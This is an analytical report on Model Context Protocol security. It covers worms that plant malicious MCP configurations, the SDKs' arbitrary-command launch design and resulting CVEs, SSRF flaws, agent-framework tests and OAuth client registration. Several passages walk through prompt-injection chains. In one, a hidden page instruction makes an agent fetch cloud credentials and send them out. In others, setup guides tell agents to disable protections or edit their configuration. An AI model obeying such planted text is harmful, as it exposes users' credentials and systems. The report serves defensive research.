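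ChainDrop targeted coding agents more directly. The attacker added settings files to the keyv repository to run malicious code when a developer opened the project in Visual Studio Code or started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, there, even if the developer had not installed a package. Unit 42 found that the worm also wrote these files into victims' projects, but the attack through Claude Code failed in the version Unit 42 examined because a file was missing from the expected folder.

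The worm also stole configuration and login files from AI coding tools. These files can contain the commands that start an agent's MCP servers and the tokens those servers use. Malware that can change the files could add a malicious MCP server, which the agent would then load like any other.

At its launch, the official MCP registry gave users little extra protection against such packages, because it left code scanning to others, including npm, or to later versions of the registry. A malicious server that got past npm's scanner could therefore be listed in the MCP registry too. However, npm can block new installations of a bad package, whichever catalogue led people to it.

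Remote MCP servers are harder to check because users do not download a package that npm could scan, and an operator can change the code at any time. Many are also short-lived. Of 464 remote servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Whoever runs a catalogue would have to keep checking the servers it lists to be sure of what they offer.

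Removing a package from npm, or an entry from the MCP registry, does not delete copies already installed. Unlike Google, which can remotely disable installed Chrome extensions, the MCP registry cannot disable those copies, so the maker of each host would have to build a way to block bad servers.

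## A launch design copied into every official MCP library

Hosts that install MCP servers from npm also have to start them. In April 2026, OX Security disclosed that MCP's official SDKs will run any command an application gives them, even if the command does not start an MCP server. OX called this a critical flaw, but Anthropic said it was expected behaviour.

### How a client starts a local server

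An application that uses a local MCP server needs to know how to start it. It usually looks this up in a configuration file, which might contain an entry like this for the weather server:

```json
{
  "weather": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["weather_server.py"]
  }
}
```

The `command` is the program to run, and `args` holds its inputs. The application passes both to the SDK, which starts the program through the operating system with the application's permissions and then connects to it over stdio. Cantina, another security company, traced these steps through the official Python and TypeScript SDKs and found the same design in both.

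The TypeScript SDK takes one precaution by starting the program directly rather than through a command shell, where special characters could trigger further commands. But neither SDK checks that the program is an MCP server before running it. If it isn't, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run.

This is harmless if the person who wrote the configuration owns the computer, since they could have typed the same command themselves. Other developer tools also run whatever command their configuration names. ARMO, a security company that accepts OX's technical findings, gives the example of Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks.

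The danger comes when someone else can influence the command. OX found several ways this could happen:

- Some AI platforms run on a shared server and let users add MCP servers through a web page. A user could then choose a command for the platform's own computer to run.
- Other platforms offered only remote MCP servers on the page, but their software still accepted local ones.
- Coding agents can often edit the configuration file on a developer's machine, so a prompt injection could make an agent add a harmful entry.
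- People copy configurations from online catalogues. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 of them, and nine published it. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, only GitHub rejected it.

MCP already had a rule for some of these cases. Cantina explains that a client with one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. This helps people who are installing a server on their own computer, but not a shared platform, where the user who approves the command may be the attacker.

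### What OX disclosed

The Hacker News (2026) names the researchers as Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar. They found the design in every official SDK, including those for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) lists ten languages with official SDKs. Popular frameworks such as LangChain and FastMCP build on these SDKs and pass the command along unchanged.

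The researchers ran their own commands on six companies' live services and reported more than 30 vulnerabilities to individual projects. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten products with CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws. Two of the products share a number, apparently by mistake, so the list contains only nine distinct CVE numbers.

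| Product | CVE number | Who or what could influence the command | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A user of the web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone, without logging in | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone, without logging in | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | A logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
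| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone, without logging in | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone, without logging in | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Someone who got around its list of allowed commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Text that the AI model read | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who altered a request for a remote server | Patched |

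OX rated all of these critical except Upsonic, which it rated high. Windsurf, an AI code editor, changed its MCP configuration without asking the user. Most other editors asked first, which gave the user a chance to stop the attack.

These cases are the strongest part of the disclosure because they show that many teams made the same mistake with the same library function. But an application that always starts the same server with a fixed command contains the same launch code and is not vulnerable in this way.

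### What the estimates can support

OX estimated that the flaw affected a supply chain with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX did not explain in its announcement how it reached any of these figures.

On OX Security's download page for the full report, the 150 million refers to downloads of the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. The number is plausible, since by Anthropic's figures developers were downloading the SDKs about 100 million times a month at the start of 2026, a rate that would reach 150 million in six or seven weeks. But the total counts repeated installations, and it includes developers who used an SDK only to write a server and never called the code that launches one. It therefore shows how widely the launch code has spread, but is little evidence of how many applications let outsiders choose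 the command.

The figure of 200,000 is harder to interpret. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* points out that OX did not show that 200,000 servers on the public internet could be attacked directly. OX's figure for publicly exposed servers was 7,000. Others soon lost this distinction, including bdtechtalks, which wrote of more than 200,000 potentially exposed public servers. OX Security's own *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* is inconsistent too. It gives "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum, and "50M+ downloads" under a headline figure of 150 million.

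Counting MCP servers cannot show how many applications are at risk, because the vulnerable program is usually the application that starts the server. Smimite, who audited an MCP server after reading OX's advisory, noted that the finding concerned untrusted launch settings in clients and was narrower than its headline suggested. Stein's total of 73,338 possible MCP servers in February 2026 is much lower than 200,000, but it counts published projects, and many people can run copies of the same one.

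OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, found over 915 public installations of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications. LangFlow let visitors change its MCP settings without logging in. This smaller count is easier to check, but it shows only that the installations were reachable, since some owners may have added their own protections.

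OX also had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, since its announcement advertises product features that detect the risky pattern in customers' code. That is good reason for caution about the large estimates, but it does not undermine the individual findings, several of which led developers to release patches.

### The maintainers' reply

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended, that the way the SDKs launch programs was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the SDKs. Anthropic did not object to publication. It had handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation four months before the disclosure, but OX describes the decision as Anthropic's.

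The argument behind this reply is that a local server is a program, so anything that starts local servers has to start programs. The project's maintainers had made the same point two weeks before the disclosure, in meeting notes that Cantina quotes: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The SDK is designed to treat the configuration as trustworthy because anyone who controls it can already decide what runs on the machine. An application that accepts configurations from strangers breaks that assumption and has to check them itself.

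The end-to-end argument supports this position, because only the application can determine whether a command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger. The maintainers also valued flexibility. MCP is meant to work with servers written in any language and started in any way, and a list of permitted commands would exclude some of them.

LangChain, FastMCP and Microsoft also described the behaviour as intended. CSO Online reports that the maintainers of several other tools, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, either took the same view or declined to make changes because they had other protections. Some tools ask the user before changing the configuration, and some run commands inside a sandbox.

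This reply is convincing for a program that one person runs on their own computer. It is weaker for shared platforms, and "secure default" overstates the safety of a function that accepts any command without a warning. OX found that few developers had tried to filter commands, and it could bypass the filters of those who had. Bustan argued that AI coding tools make this worse, because developers who use them probably won't question a library's design if the model doesn't flag a problem with it.

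### What a repair would break

OX proposed several changes to the SDKs. The strictest would let them launch only servers that the developer had declared in advance. A user could choose "weather" from a list, and the application would look up the matching command, so no text from the user would become part of a command.

If the SDKs enforced this rule, every existing local server would stop working until someone declared it. Many applications are designed to let people add servers that the applications' developers have never heard of, so they would also need a safe way to approve new declarations. Replacing the stdio connection altogether would be even more disruptive because it would break existing local servers (MCPProxy, 2026).

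Declarations would protect users only if an attacker could not change them. In Windsurf, the agent could edit the configuration file. If it could also edit the list of declared servers, a prompt injection could still make it add a harmful one.

OX also suggested that the SDKs block dangerous programs, such as command shells, by default, but it got around similar restrictions in two of the products it tested. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain commands, including `npx`. Hosts start many ordinary MCP servers with `npx`, so blocking it would break those servers, but allowing it lets through almost anything unless the application also checks what `npx` will run.

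The mildest proposal was a setting, such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, that developers would have to turn on before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. Bustan told bdtechtalks that this would keep the protocol useful. Most developers could adapt by changing a line of code, and security reviewers could search for the setting. But if most hosts needed it to let users add servers, developers might turn it on without thinking.

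npm later accepted a similar cost when it stopped running install scripts by default, although some legitimate packages need them. That change shows that the maintainers of a shared tool can turn off a dangerous default after years of use, but npm could at least keep installing the many packages that have no install scripts. Every local MCP server needs a launch command.

### What has changed since

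The project has kept the launch design but explained its assumptions more clearly. According to MCPProxy, Anthropic updated its guidance to say that stdio adapters "should be used with caution", a change OX's researchers considered ineffective. In early April 2026, the Python SDK's security policy covered only how to report a vulnerability. By July, the project had published Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which covers the specification and all official SDKs and describes what they are meant to protect against.

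Under this policy, the SDKs do not protect a client and a local server from each other, because a malicious server can already run code once the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server's process. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions has to enforce that limit separately, because the SDK's "stdio transport is not a sandbox." The maintainers will still treat a flaw as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the affected code over a remote connection or use the flaw to escape a sandbox.

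The policy also addresses the risk of one mistake appearing in many libraries. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers must check whether the others have it too, so that they can release the fixes together. Otherwise attackers could learn from the first fix what to look for in the SDKs not yet fixed. The Model Context Protocol project also lists the isolation of local servers as a topic for one of its working groups, so it may yet add protection there.

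Most of the repairs have been in applications. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had released patches by the time OX published its list. Cantina describes a separate report of the same kind of attack, after which Cursor stopped its agent from changing MCP configuration files without approval. But repairing each application separately can be slow. OX told LangFlow's maintainers about the problem on 11 January 2026, and they did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

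### Gaps between the specification and the code

SDKs can also spread unintended flaws. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the official Python and TypeScript SDKs enforced rules in the November 2025 version of the specification. The specification includes a schema, a machine-readable description of each message, which might require a number to be between 0 and 1 or a piece of text to be a valid web address. The researchers' software compared the schema with each SDK's checks, then gave the SDK invalid values to see whether it accepted them.

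The specification also has rules written in ordinary prose, such as those on when a server may ask the user for information. For these, the software used a language model, GPT-5.5, to read each rule alongside the relevant code and judge whether a required check was missing. A wider review of the code, with practical tests where possible, confirmed only 5 of the model's 39 suspected gaps, compared with 27 of the 44 that came from the schema.

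The researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, and the SDKs' developers reproduced them. Of the 25 different gaps, seven appeared in both SDKs, 12 only in TypeScript and six only in Python. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs shared some mistakes, but here most mistakes were in only one of the two.

Two existing test suites had found none of these gaps. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official suite, and an independent suite from Yaw Labs gave them scores of 96 and 94. These suites mostly send valid messages to a running server and check that it responds correctly, so they rarely test whether it rejects invalid ones. A test program built on an official SDK may also be unable to send invalid messages because its own copy of the SDK blocks them.

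To see whether real services had these gaps, Sun and colleagues tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Their test program, which did not rely on an SDK, sent malformed addresses for the client's website and icon during the opening handshake. All 32 servers that completed the handshake accepted both addresses.

The servers were stricter when the bad value was part of a request they had to act on. When the researchers asked for a document using a malformed identifier, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected the identifier, five searched for the document and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request. Some servers therefore had checks that caught values the SDK might have let through.

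Most of the gaps look minor. Of the 27 that came from the schema, 21 were failures to check the format of an address or of encoded data. A malformed icon address does no harm unless a program later displays, stores or opens it without checking, and a server that never uses the client's icon has little reason to reject it. In another case, the Python SDK accepted 1,001 for a setting that should be between 0 and 1. The client uses this setting to decide how much weight to give cost when it chooses a model, so the most likely result is a poor choice.

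The five gaps in the prose rules could matter more. One is that the TypeScript SDK lacks an authorisation check that the specification requires. Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers have fixed the gaps, so outsiders cannot yet judge how dangerous the missing check is. Nothing Sun and colleagues have published is as serious as the commands that OX ran on live services. They finished their tests by 10 July 2026, before the new version of the protocol abolished the handshake, so the results for the 32 servers may not apply to newer software.

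### One repair for many applications

The launch design and the missing checks both spread through the SDKs, but the missing checks should be much easier to fix. If the SDKs start to reject malformed addresses, programs that follow the specification can keep working unchanged. A stricter launch rule would break programs that work as their developers intended, so the maintainers would first have to agree that the extra safety was worth breaking them. The OpenSSL project could fix Heartbleed by discarding messages that no legitimate program would send.

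Having many SDKs did not reduce the risk from the launch design, because developers had copied it into each of them. A company that switched from the Python SDK to the Go SDK would have kept the same risk. Switching between the Python and TypeScript SDKs could have avoided some of the gaps that Sun and colleagues found, but it would have introduced others.

The SDKs are also where a single change could protect the most applications. Without one, each of the more than 200 affected open-source projects that OX counted has to find and repair its own mistake. Updates to the SDKs can spread quickly. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that Cloudflare's separate software kit for agents, like the four main SDKs, supported the July 2026 version from the first day, and that customers such as Sentry and Linear adopted it right away. But as with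 npm's new default, a repair would not protect applications that stayed on an older version or turned on an "unsafe" setting.

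## The same flaws in MCP servers that share no code

In May 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argued that a common flaw in MCP servers was structural, and predicted that teams would produce it even if they shared no code or owner. By October five organisations, including Google, JPMorgan Chase and France's digital directorate, had fixed flaws of this kind that he had reported. The launch design that OX criticised had spread through the SDKs, so maintainers could change it there, but there is no single library to repair if developers make the same mistake separately.

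### How server-side request forgery works

The flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. Many MCP servers have a tool that fetches a web page or file from an address the model supplies. A server inside a company's network can often reach internal systems that an outsider usually can't.

Suppose an MCP server on a rented cloud machine offers a tool that turns web pages into plain text. An attacker hides an instruction in a page that an agent will read, telling it to convert the page at `http://169.254.169.254/`. Many cloud providers use that address for a service that only the machine itself can reach and that may give out the machine's credentials. The server fetches the credentials and returns them to the agent like any other page. Another hidden instruction could make the agent send them to the attacker.

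The obvious fix is to refuse internal addresses, but a simple check is easy to get around. Mohiuddin described two ways to do so in June in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that lists his surname as Syed. An attacker can supply a public address that redirects to an internal one, or use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects a moment later. The server therefore has to check the numerical address as it connects, and again after every redirect.

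Several unrelated projects have got this wrong. The server mcp-searxng compared domain names with a block list but did not look up the addresses they pointed to, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) recorded an SSRF flaw in versions of mcp-fetch-server before 1.1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a new one in version 1.1.0, in the functions that validate addresses. OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes a possible way around an earlier fix in a server for open-data websites.

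### Google's flaw and four others

Google's account of its flaw is the most detailed. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases can also send requests to web services. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), a record Google supplied, the toolbox did some basic cleaning of its inputs but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a path (the part of a web address after the site's name) that made the web service reply with a redirect to an internal system, and the toolbox would send its request there.

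The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google credited Mohiuddin with finding it and rated it 8.0 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not added its own score when it published *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known attacks as of 31 July. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding.

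Mohiuddin is the main source for the other four cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays Mohiuddin's account of a JPMorgan server for searching documentation. One of the server's two tools for fetching content checked each domain against a list of allowed domains, but the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin rates the problem as medium severity and says that JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed it and deployed a fix.

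JPMorgan had adapted this server from an Amazon Web Services project, so it shared code with another company's server. But according to Mohiuddin, the Amazon version never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan did not inherit the flaw. Someone on the team also knew to check addresses, since one of the two tools checked them.

Weaviate, a database company, limited the addresses its Google module could connect to. The French directorate's server for the national open-data platform had fetched addresses supplied by others. The fifth organisation was the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings.

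These are all cases of SSRF, but the details differ. Google's toolbox followed redirects it should have checked, while one of JPMorgan's tools had no check. So "the same flaw" means the same broad category, and a category that broad will turn up in many places.

### Whether MCP makes the flaw more likely

Mohiuddin called the run of reports "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". But SSRF is also common in software unrelated to MCP. CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, lists cases in the search program Apache Solr and in Spinnaker, which companies use to release software. In August 2026 attackers exploited an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for developing AI models (Ahmed 2026, *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow*). Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* calls SSRF in MCP one of two "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging".

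If any program that fetches addresses is prone to SSRF, unrelated teams would write MCP servers with this flaw even if MCP made no difference. The prediction would come true either way, so its success does little to support Mohiuddin's explanation.

Five findings are also hard to interpret without knowing how many servers he examined. Suppose that 5% of ordinary programs that fetch addresses have an SSRF flaw, and that the rate is the same for MCP servers. Someone who tested 100 MCP servers would have a 56% chance of finding the flaw in at least five. Someone who tested only ten would have a chance of about 1 in 16,000, so if they did find five, they could reasonably conclude that MCP servers were worse than average.

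A proper test would compare MCP servers with ordinary web services that also fetch addresses for their callers. The two groups would need to be similar in age, size and programming language, because new and hastily written projects may have more flaws whatever protocol they use. MCP would be a plausible cause if 12% of the MCP servers and 5% of the others had SSRF flaws, but not if both figures were 12%. It would be especially useful to compare ordinary web interfaces and MCP servers that offer the same company's data, because the same people may have written both.

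There are reasons to expect a difference. Mohiuddin's draft points out that servers trust the host to have vetted a tool's inputs, but a model chose those inputs, and an attacker may have influenced the model. A developer who would never trust an address typed by a stranger may trust one from the company's own agent. MCP could also make SSRF more dangerous without making it more common, because an attacker could reach the flaw through any email or web page that an agent reads.

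MCP's specification does have binding security requirements, contrary to the draft's other explanation. For example, it requires an authorisation check that Sun and colleagues found missing from the TypeScript SDK. Developers don't always follow MCP's guidance, which warns them to check where incoming connections come from. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that Google's toolbox gave users no way to check the host until version 0.25.0. Even then, it accepted every host by default to avoid breaking existing installations.

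### Protocol pivoting and prompt injection

Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) also argues that the designers of MCP, A2A and similar protocols each assumed that theirs would operate alone, and that an attacker can exploit the trust between the protocols when a system combines them. In the attack it describes, a hidden instruction first makes an agent call an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then passes a task through A2A to a second agent, which acts with the first one's authority. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

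This is arguably ordinary prompt injection with more steps rather than a new class of attack. It works only if the first agent obeys text it should have ignored, and an agent that did so could cause similar harm through two MCP tools, without a second protocol. The draft notes that earlier work described attackers moving between tools within MCP.

The second protocol may lose information, because the second agent sees a request from a trusted partner and may have no way to learn that it began with a stranger's web page. This is a real weakness in how agents pass on authority. The five fixes show that servers fetched addresses they should have refused, but they are not evidence of this weakness because they don't show anyone moving from one protocol to another. The draft's scanner for MCP flaws had also been tried only on purpose-built test programs.

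Google could fix its toolbox by checking addresses, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes the available defences against prompt injection as partial at best.

### Two counts of MCP vulnerabilities

Published vulnerability records give a broader picture than one researcher's reports. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, 35 from the US vulnerability database and 18 from problem reports on the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) starts with 119 records that mention MCP and keeps 24. Most of the rest concern something else with the same initials, such as a computer chip, and others are duplicates or incomplete.

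| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command injection (input that runs as a system command) | 27 | 7 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 9 | 5 |
| Running an attacker's code by other means | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 |
| SSRF | 3 | No separate category |
| SQL injection (input that alters a database query) | 2 | 0 |
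| Other | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 24 |

SSRF accounts for only 3 of the 53 flaws, although 14.8% of the tools in the 100 popular servers were mainly for web access. Both sets of records end in February 2026, before Mohiuddin's reports. They also reflect what researchers chose to look for, so someone who searches specifically for SSRF will find more of it.

The more common flaws have much the same cause as SSRF. A server takes text from outside and uses it in a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without checking it properly. According to He and colleagues, poor input checking caused 18 of their 24 cases. Only five of the 24 were in SDKs, the official shared libraries, while 11 were in servers and eight in clients. However, three of the 11 server flaws were in a single program, Anthropic's own server for the version-control tool Git.

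The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they searched for the same term over nearly the same period. They also disagree about what counts as a server vulnerability. Shi and colleagues identified 35 among 116 database records, while He and colleagues found 11 among 119.

Other studies suggest flaws are widespread. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) used automated tools to examine the code of 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 86% of them, though attackers can't always exploit such weaknesses. In October, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported verified flaws in 118 servers. Neither figure shows that MCP servers are less secure than comparable software.

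Of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied, maintainers fixed 33 as a high priority and another eight with less urgency. They replied to nine reports without fixing the problem and ignored three. Repairs took an average of 37 days, and the unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. A typical fix took about 200 lines of code, and four of the 41 repairs that the researchers could examine left the flaw exploitable.

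Shi and colleagues also tried a defence that works without changing the server's code. They rewrote tool descriptions to warn the model about likely attacks, and made the model reconsider each call. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of successful attacks fell from 56.6% to 0.04%. A warning about the wrong kind of flaw, without the reconsideration step, still reduced it to 9.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the model more cautious in general. They tested only malicious prompts, so they could not measure how often a more cautious model would refuse legitimate requests.

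### Three agent frameworks with the same weakest phase

Similar failures appear in agent frameworks, or harnesses, the software that runs an agent and manages its tools, memory and permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) tested three open-source frameworks (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes) on 128 simulated tasks. In each task, the user asked for something harmless, and the agent came across a malicious instruction in material such as a web page, a message or a setup guide. Each task was run three times, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged the results. On a sample of 360 runs, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded matched fixed checks 89.7% of the time.

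They tested six models in 14 combinations with the frameworks. Attacks succeeded in between 12.6% and 80.9% of runs, although the agents completed the user's task in at least 75%. Four of the models ran on all three frameworks:

| Model | Attack success on OpenClaw | On Nanobot | On Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
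| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, but nearly a third of attacks still succeeded.

Bai and colleagues divided the tasks into six phases of an agent's work, including installing extensions, using stored memory and recovering from an incident. On all three frameworks, attacks succeeded most often during configuration, when the agent sets up connections, passwords and security rules. For example, a malicious setup guide might include an instruction to turn off a protection as part of an installation the user requested.

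If each framework's weakest phase were random, all three would have the same one only 1 time in 36. But the three results were not independent, because every framework was tested on the same 22 configuration tasks with the same four models. Those tasks may have been harder than the others. The models may also have learned to follow setup instructions closely, since users usually want that. Or all three frameworks may be designed to let the model change security settings that it should not control.

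Both the framework and the model affected how often attacks succeeded overall. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate on every framework, though only barely on Hermes. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which tested seven frameworks on 328 cases, also found that changing either the framework or the model substantially altered how well the system contained an attack.

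Neither result shows what causes the weakness in configuration. Researchers could test this by changing one framework so that a person had to approve every security setting through a step the model couldn't control, then repeating the same tasks with the same models. A large fall in successful attacks would suggest that the framework's design is the cause. OX's findings about Windsurf give some support to this explanation, since most other editors asked the user before changing MCP settings.

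### What splitting the protocol would change

If 1,000 servers use the same faulty library, one exploit may work against all of them, and one update can repair them. When developers make the same mistake separately, an attacker has to find the vulnerable input in each server, and each developer has to write a fix. In the model of correlated failure, a shared library mainly raises ρ, the correlation between failures, while a bad habit mainly raises p, each server's own chance of failing. An attacker who automates the search for vulnerable inputs can still make many servers fail at about the same time.

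If three incompatible protocols replaced MCP, a mistake in one specification or its SDKs would reach fewer agents. Attackers might also have to adapt their tools to each protocol, which would remove an advantage that Shi and colleagues attribute to standardisation. But developers would still write tools that fetch URLs and run commands, often with help from the same few coding models, and agents built on the same models would still be vulnerable to the same injected instructions. The failures would still not be independent, just as Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without sharing code.

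Splitting the protocol could even make bad habits harder to correct. With one protocol, the maintainers of each official SDK could add a function that fetches addresses safely, so that developers need not write their own checks. Three groups would have to do that work if there were three protocols, each with fewer people to review it. Under any protocol, operators can use the operating system to restrict which addresses a server can contact, as Mohiuddin's draft recommends, so that a forgotten check in the server's code does not expose the internal network.

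## MCP's changing authorisation rules

MCP has one specification, so its maintainers can correct a design mistake for every developer who follows it. They have done this several times with the authorisation rules, which control who may use a remote server. In November 2025 they recommended a safer way for programs to identify themselves, but kept the old method so existing software would still work. Six months later, researchers reported flaws in the old method at 115 of the 119 servers they tested.

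### What a remote server has to decide

Anyone on the internet can send a request to a public MCP server. Before acting on it, the server may need to check who the user is, which program is making the request, and what the user has allowed that program to do. A weather service may not need these checks, but a server that can read a company's sales records does. A local server mostly avoids the problem because the host starts it under the user's own account.

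MCP uses OAuth, the web standard that Cyberhaven's attacker exploited. Suppose a user wants Notes Assistant, an imaginary desktop program, to read documents through a remote MCP server:

1. The program contacts the MCP server, which refuses the request and gives the address of an authorisation server, a service that logs users in.
2. The program opens that address in the user's browser. It supplies a client ID, which identifies the program, along with the permissions it wants and a redirect address for the reply.
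3. The user logs in and sees a consent screen with the program's name.
4. If the user approves, the authorisation server sends a one-time code to the redirect address.
5. The program exchanges the code for an access token, which it includes in each later request to the MCP server.

The program also creates a secret for each login. It sends a scrambled version in step 2 and the original in step 5, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. This protection is called PKCE.

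OAuth normally relies on developers to register their program with each service in advance and obtain a client ID. That doesn't suit agents, because users can connect them to servers the developers have never heard of. Kenton Varda, an engineer quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that MCP therefore needed programs to register automatically, a feature of OAuth that almost nobody had implemented before.

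### The rules from 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorisation rules. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP's designers had in mind a single AI application and a local server. Developers who put servers on the internet had to invent their own login systems or do without.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the protocol added OAuth in March 2025. This gave remote servers a standard login method, but in the specification's main example, each MCP server was also its own authorisation server. Parecki (2025), who helps write the OAuth standards, objected that the two could be separate services. Many companies already had an authorisation server or could buy one, and a developer who only wanted to offer a few tools had little reason to build another.

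The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol separated the two roles. It also addressed the risk that a malicious server could reuse a token elsewhere. A weather server, for example, might receive a token that also worked on the user's calendar. Under the June rules, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. A server also may not pass the user's token on to another service, which might wrongly assume that someone had already checked it.

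In November 2025 the maintainers changed how programs register, as the next part of this section explains. They also let servers ask for further permissions when a task needs them, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Programs therefore have less need to request every permission at the start.

The July 2026 version dealt with a problem for client programs that use many servers. An attacker who runs one of the authorisation servers can try to confuse the client about which server has replied, so that it sends the attacker a code issued by an honest server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that authorisation servers should now include their identity in the reply, and that clients must check it if it is there. Clients must also keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate.

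Authorisation has remained optional. The specification says that remote servers should follow the OAuth rules, but a server that lets anyone in still complies.

### Dynamic Client Registration and its replacement

In March 2025, MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). Notes Assistant would send its name and redirect address to the authorisation server, which would store them and return a new client ID. Nobody has to approve the registration, and many servers do not check whether the details are true.

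An attacker can therefore register another program called "Notes Assistant" with a redirect address on the attacker's website. The attacker then sends the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim logs in and approves the familiar name, the code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token. PKCE does not help because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

DCR is also inconvenient for honest users. According to an August 2025 post by the Model Context Protocol project, someone who uses the same application on Windows and a Mac creates two registrations. An administrator might find thousands of records for one application, with no safe way to tell a program that its registration has expired.

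With the replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), the program's developer publishes its details on the web. The address of that document is the client ID:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://notes.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Notes Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:4000/done"]
}
```

When the user starts to log in, the authorisation server downloads the document. It checks that the ID matches the document's address and that the requested redirect address is listed there. An attacker who uses this ID with a different redirect address gets an error. Every copy of the program can use the same document, so the authorisation server does not have to store a registration for each one.

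CIMD does not prevent all impersonation. An attacker can still publish a document on another domain and call their own program "Notes Assistant". The authorisation server can now identify the domain behind the name, but this protects users only if the server shows them the domain or accepts only domains it trusts. A malicious program on the user's own computer could also use the genuine ID and intercept the reply at the local redirect address, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) acknowledge in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought CIMD into MCP. DCR has the same weakness.

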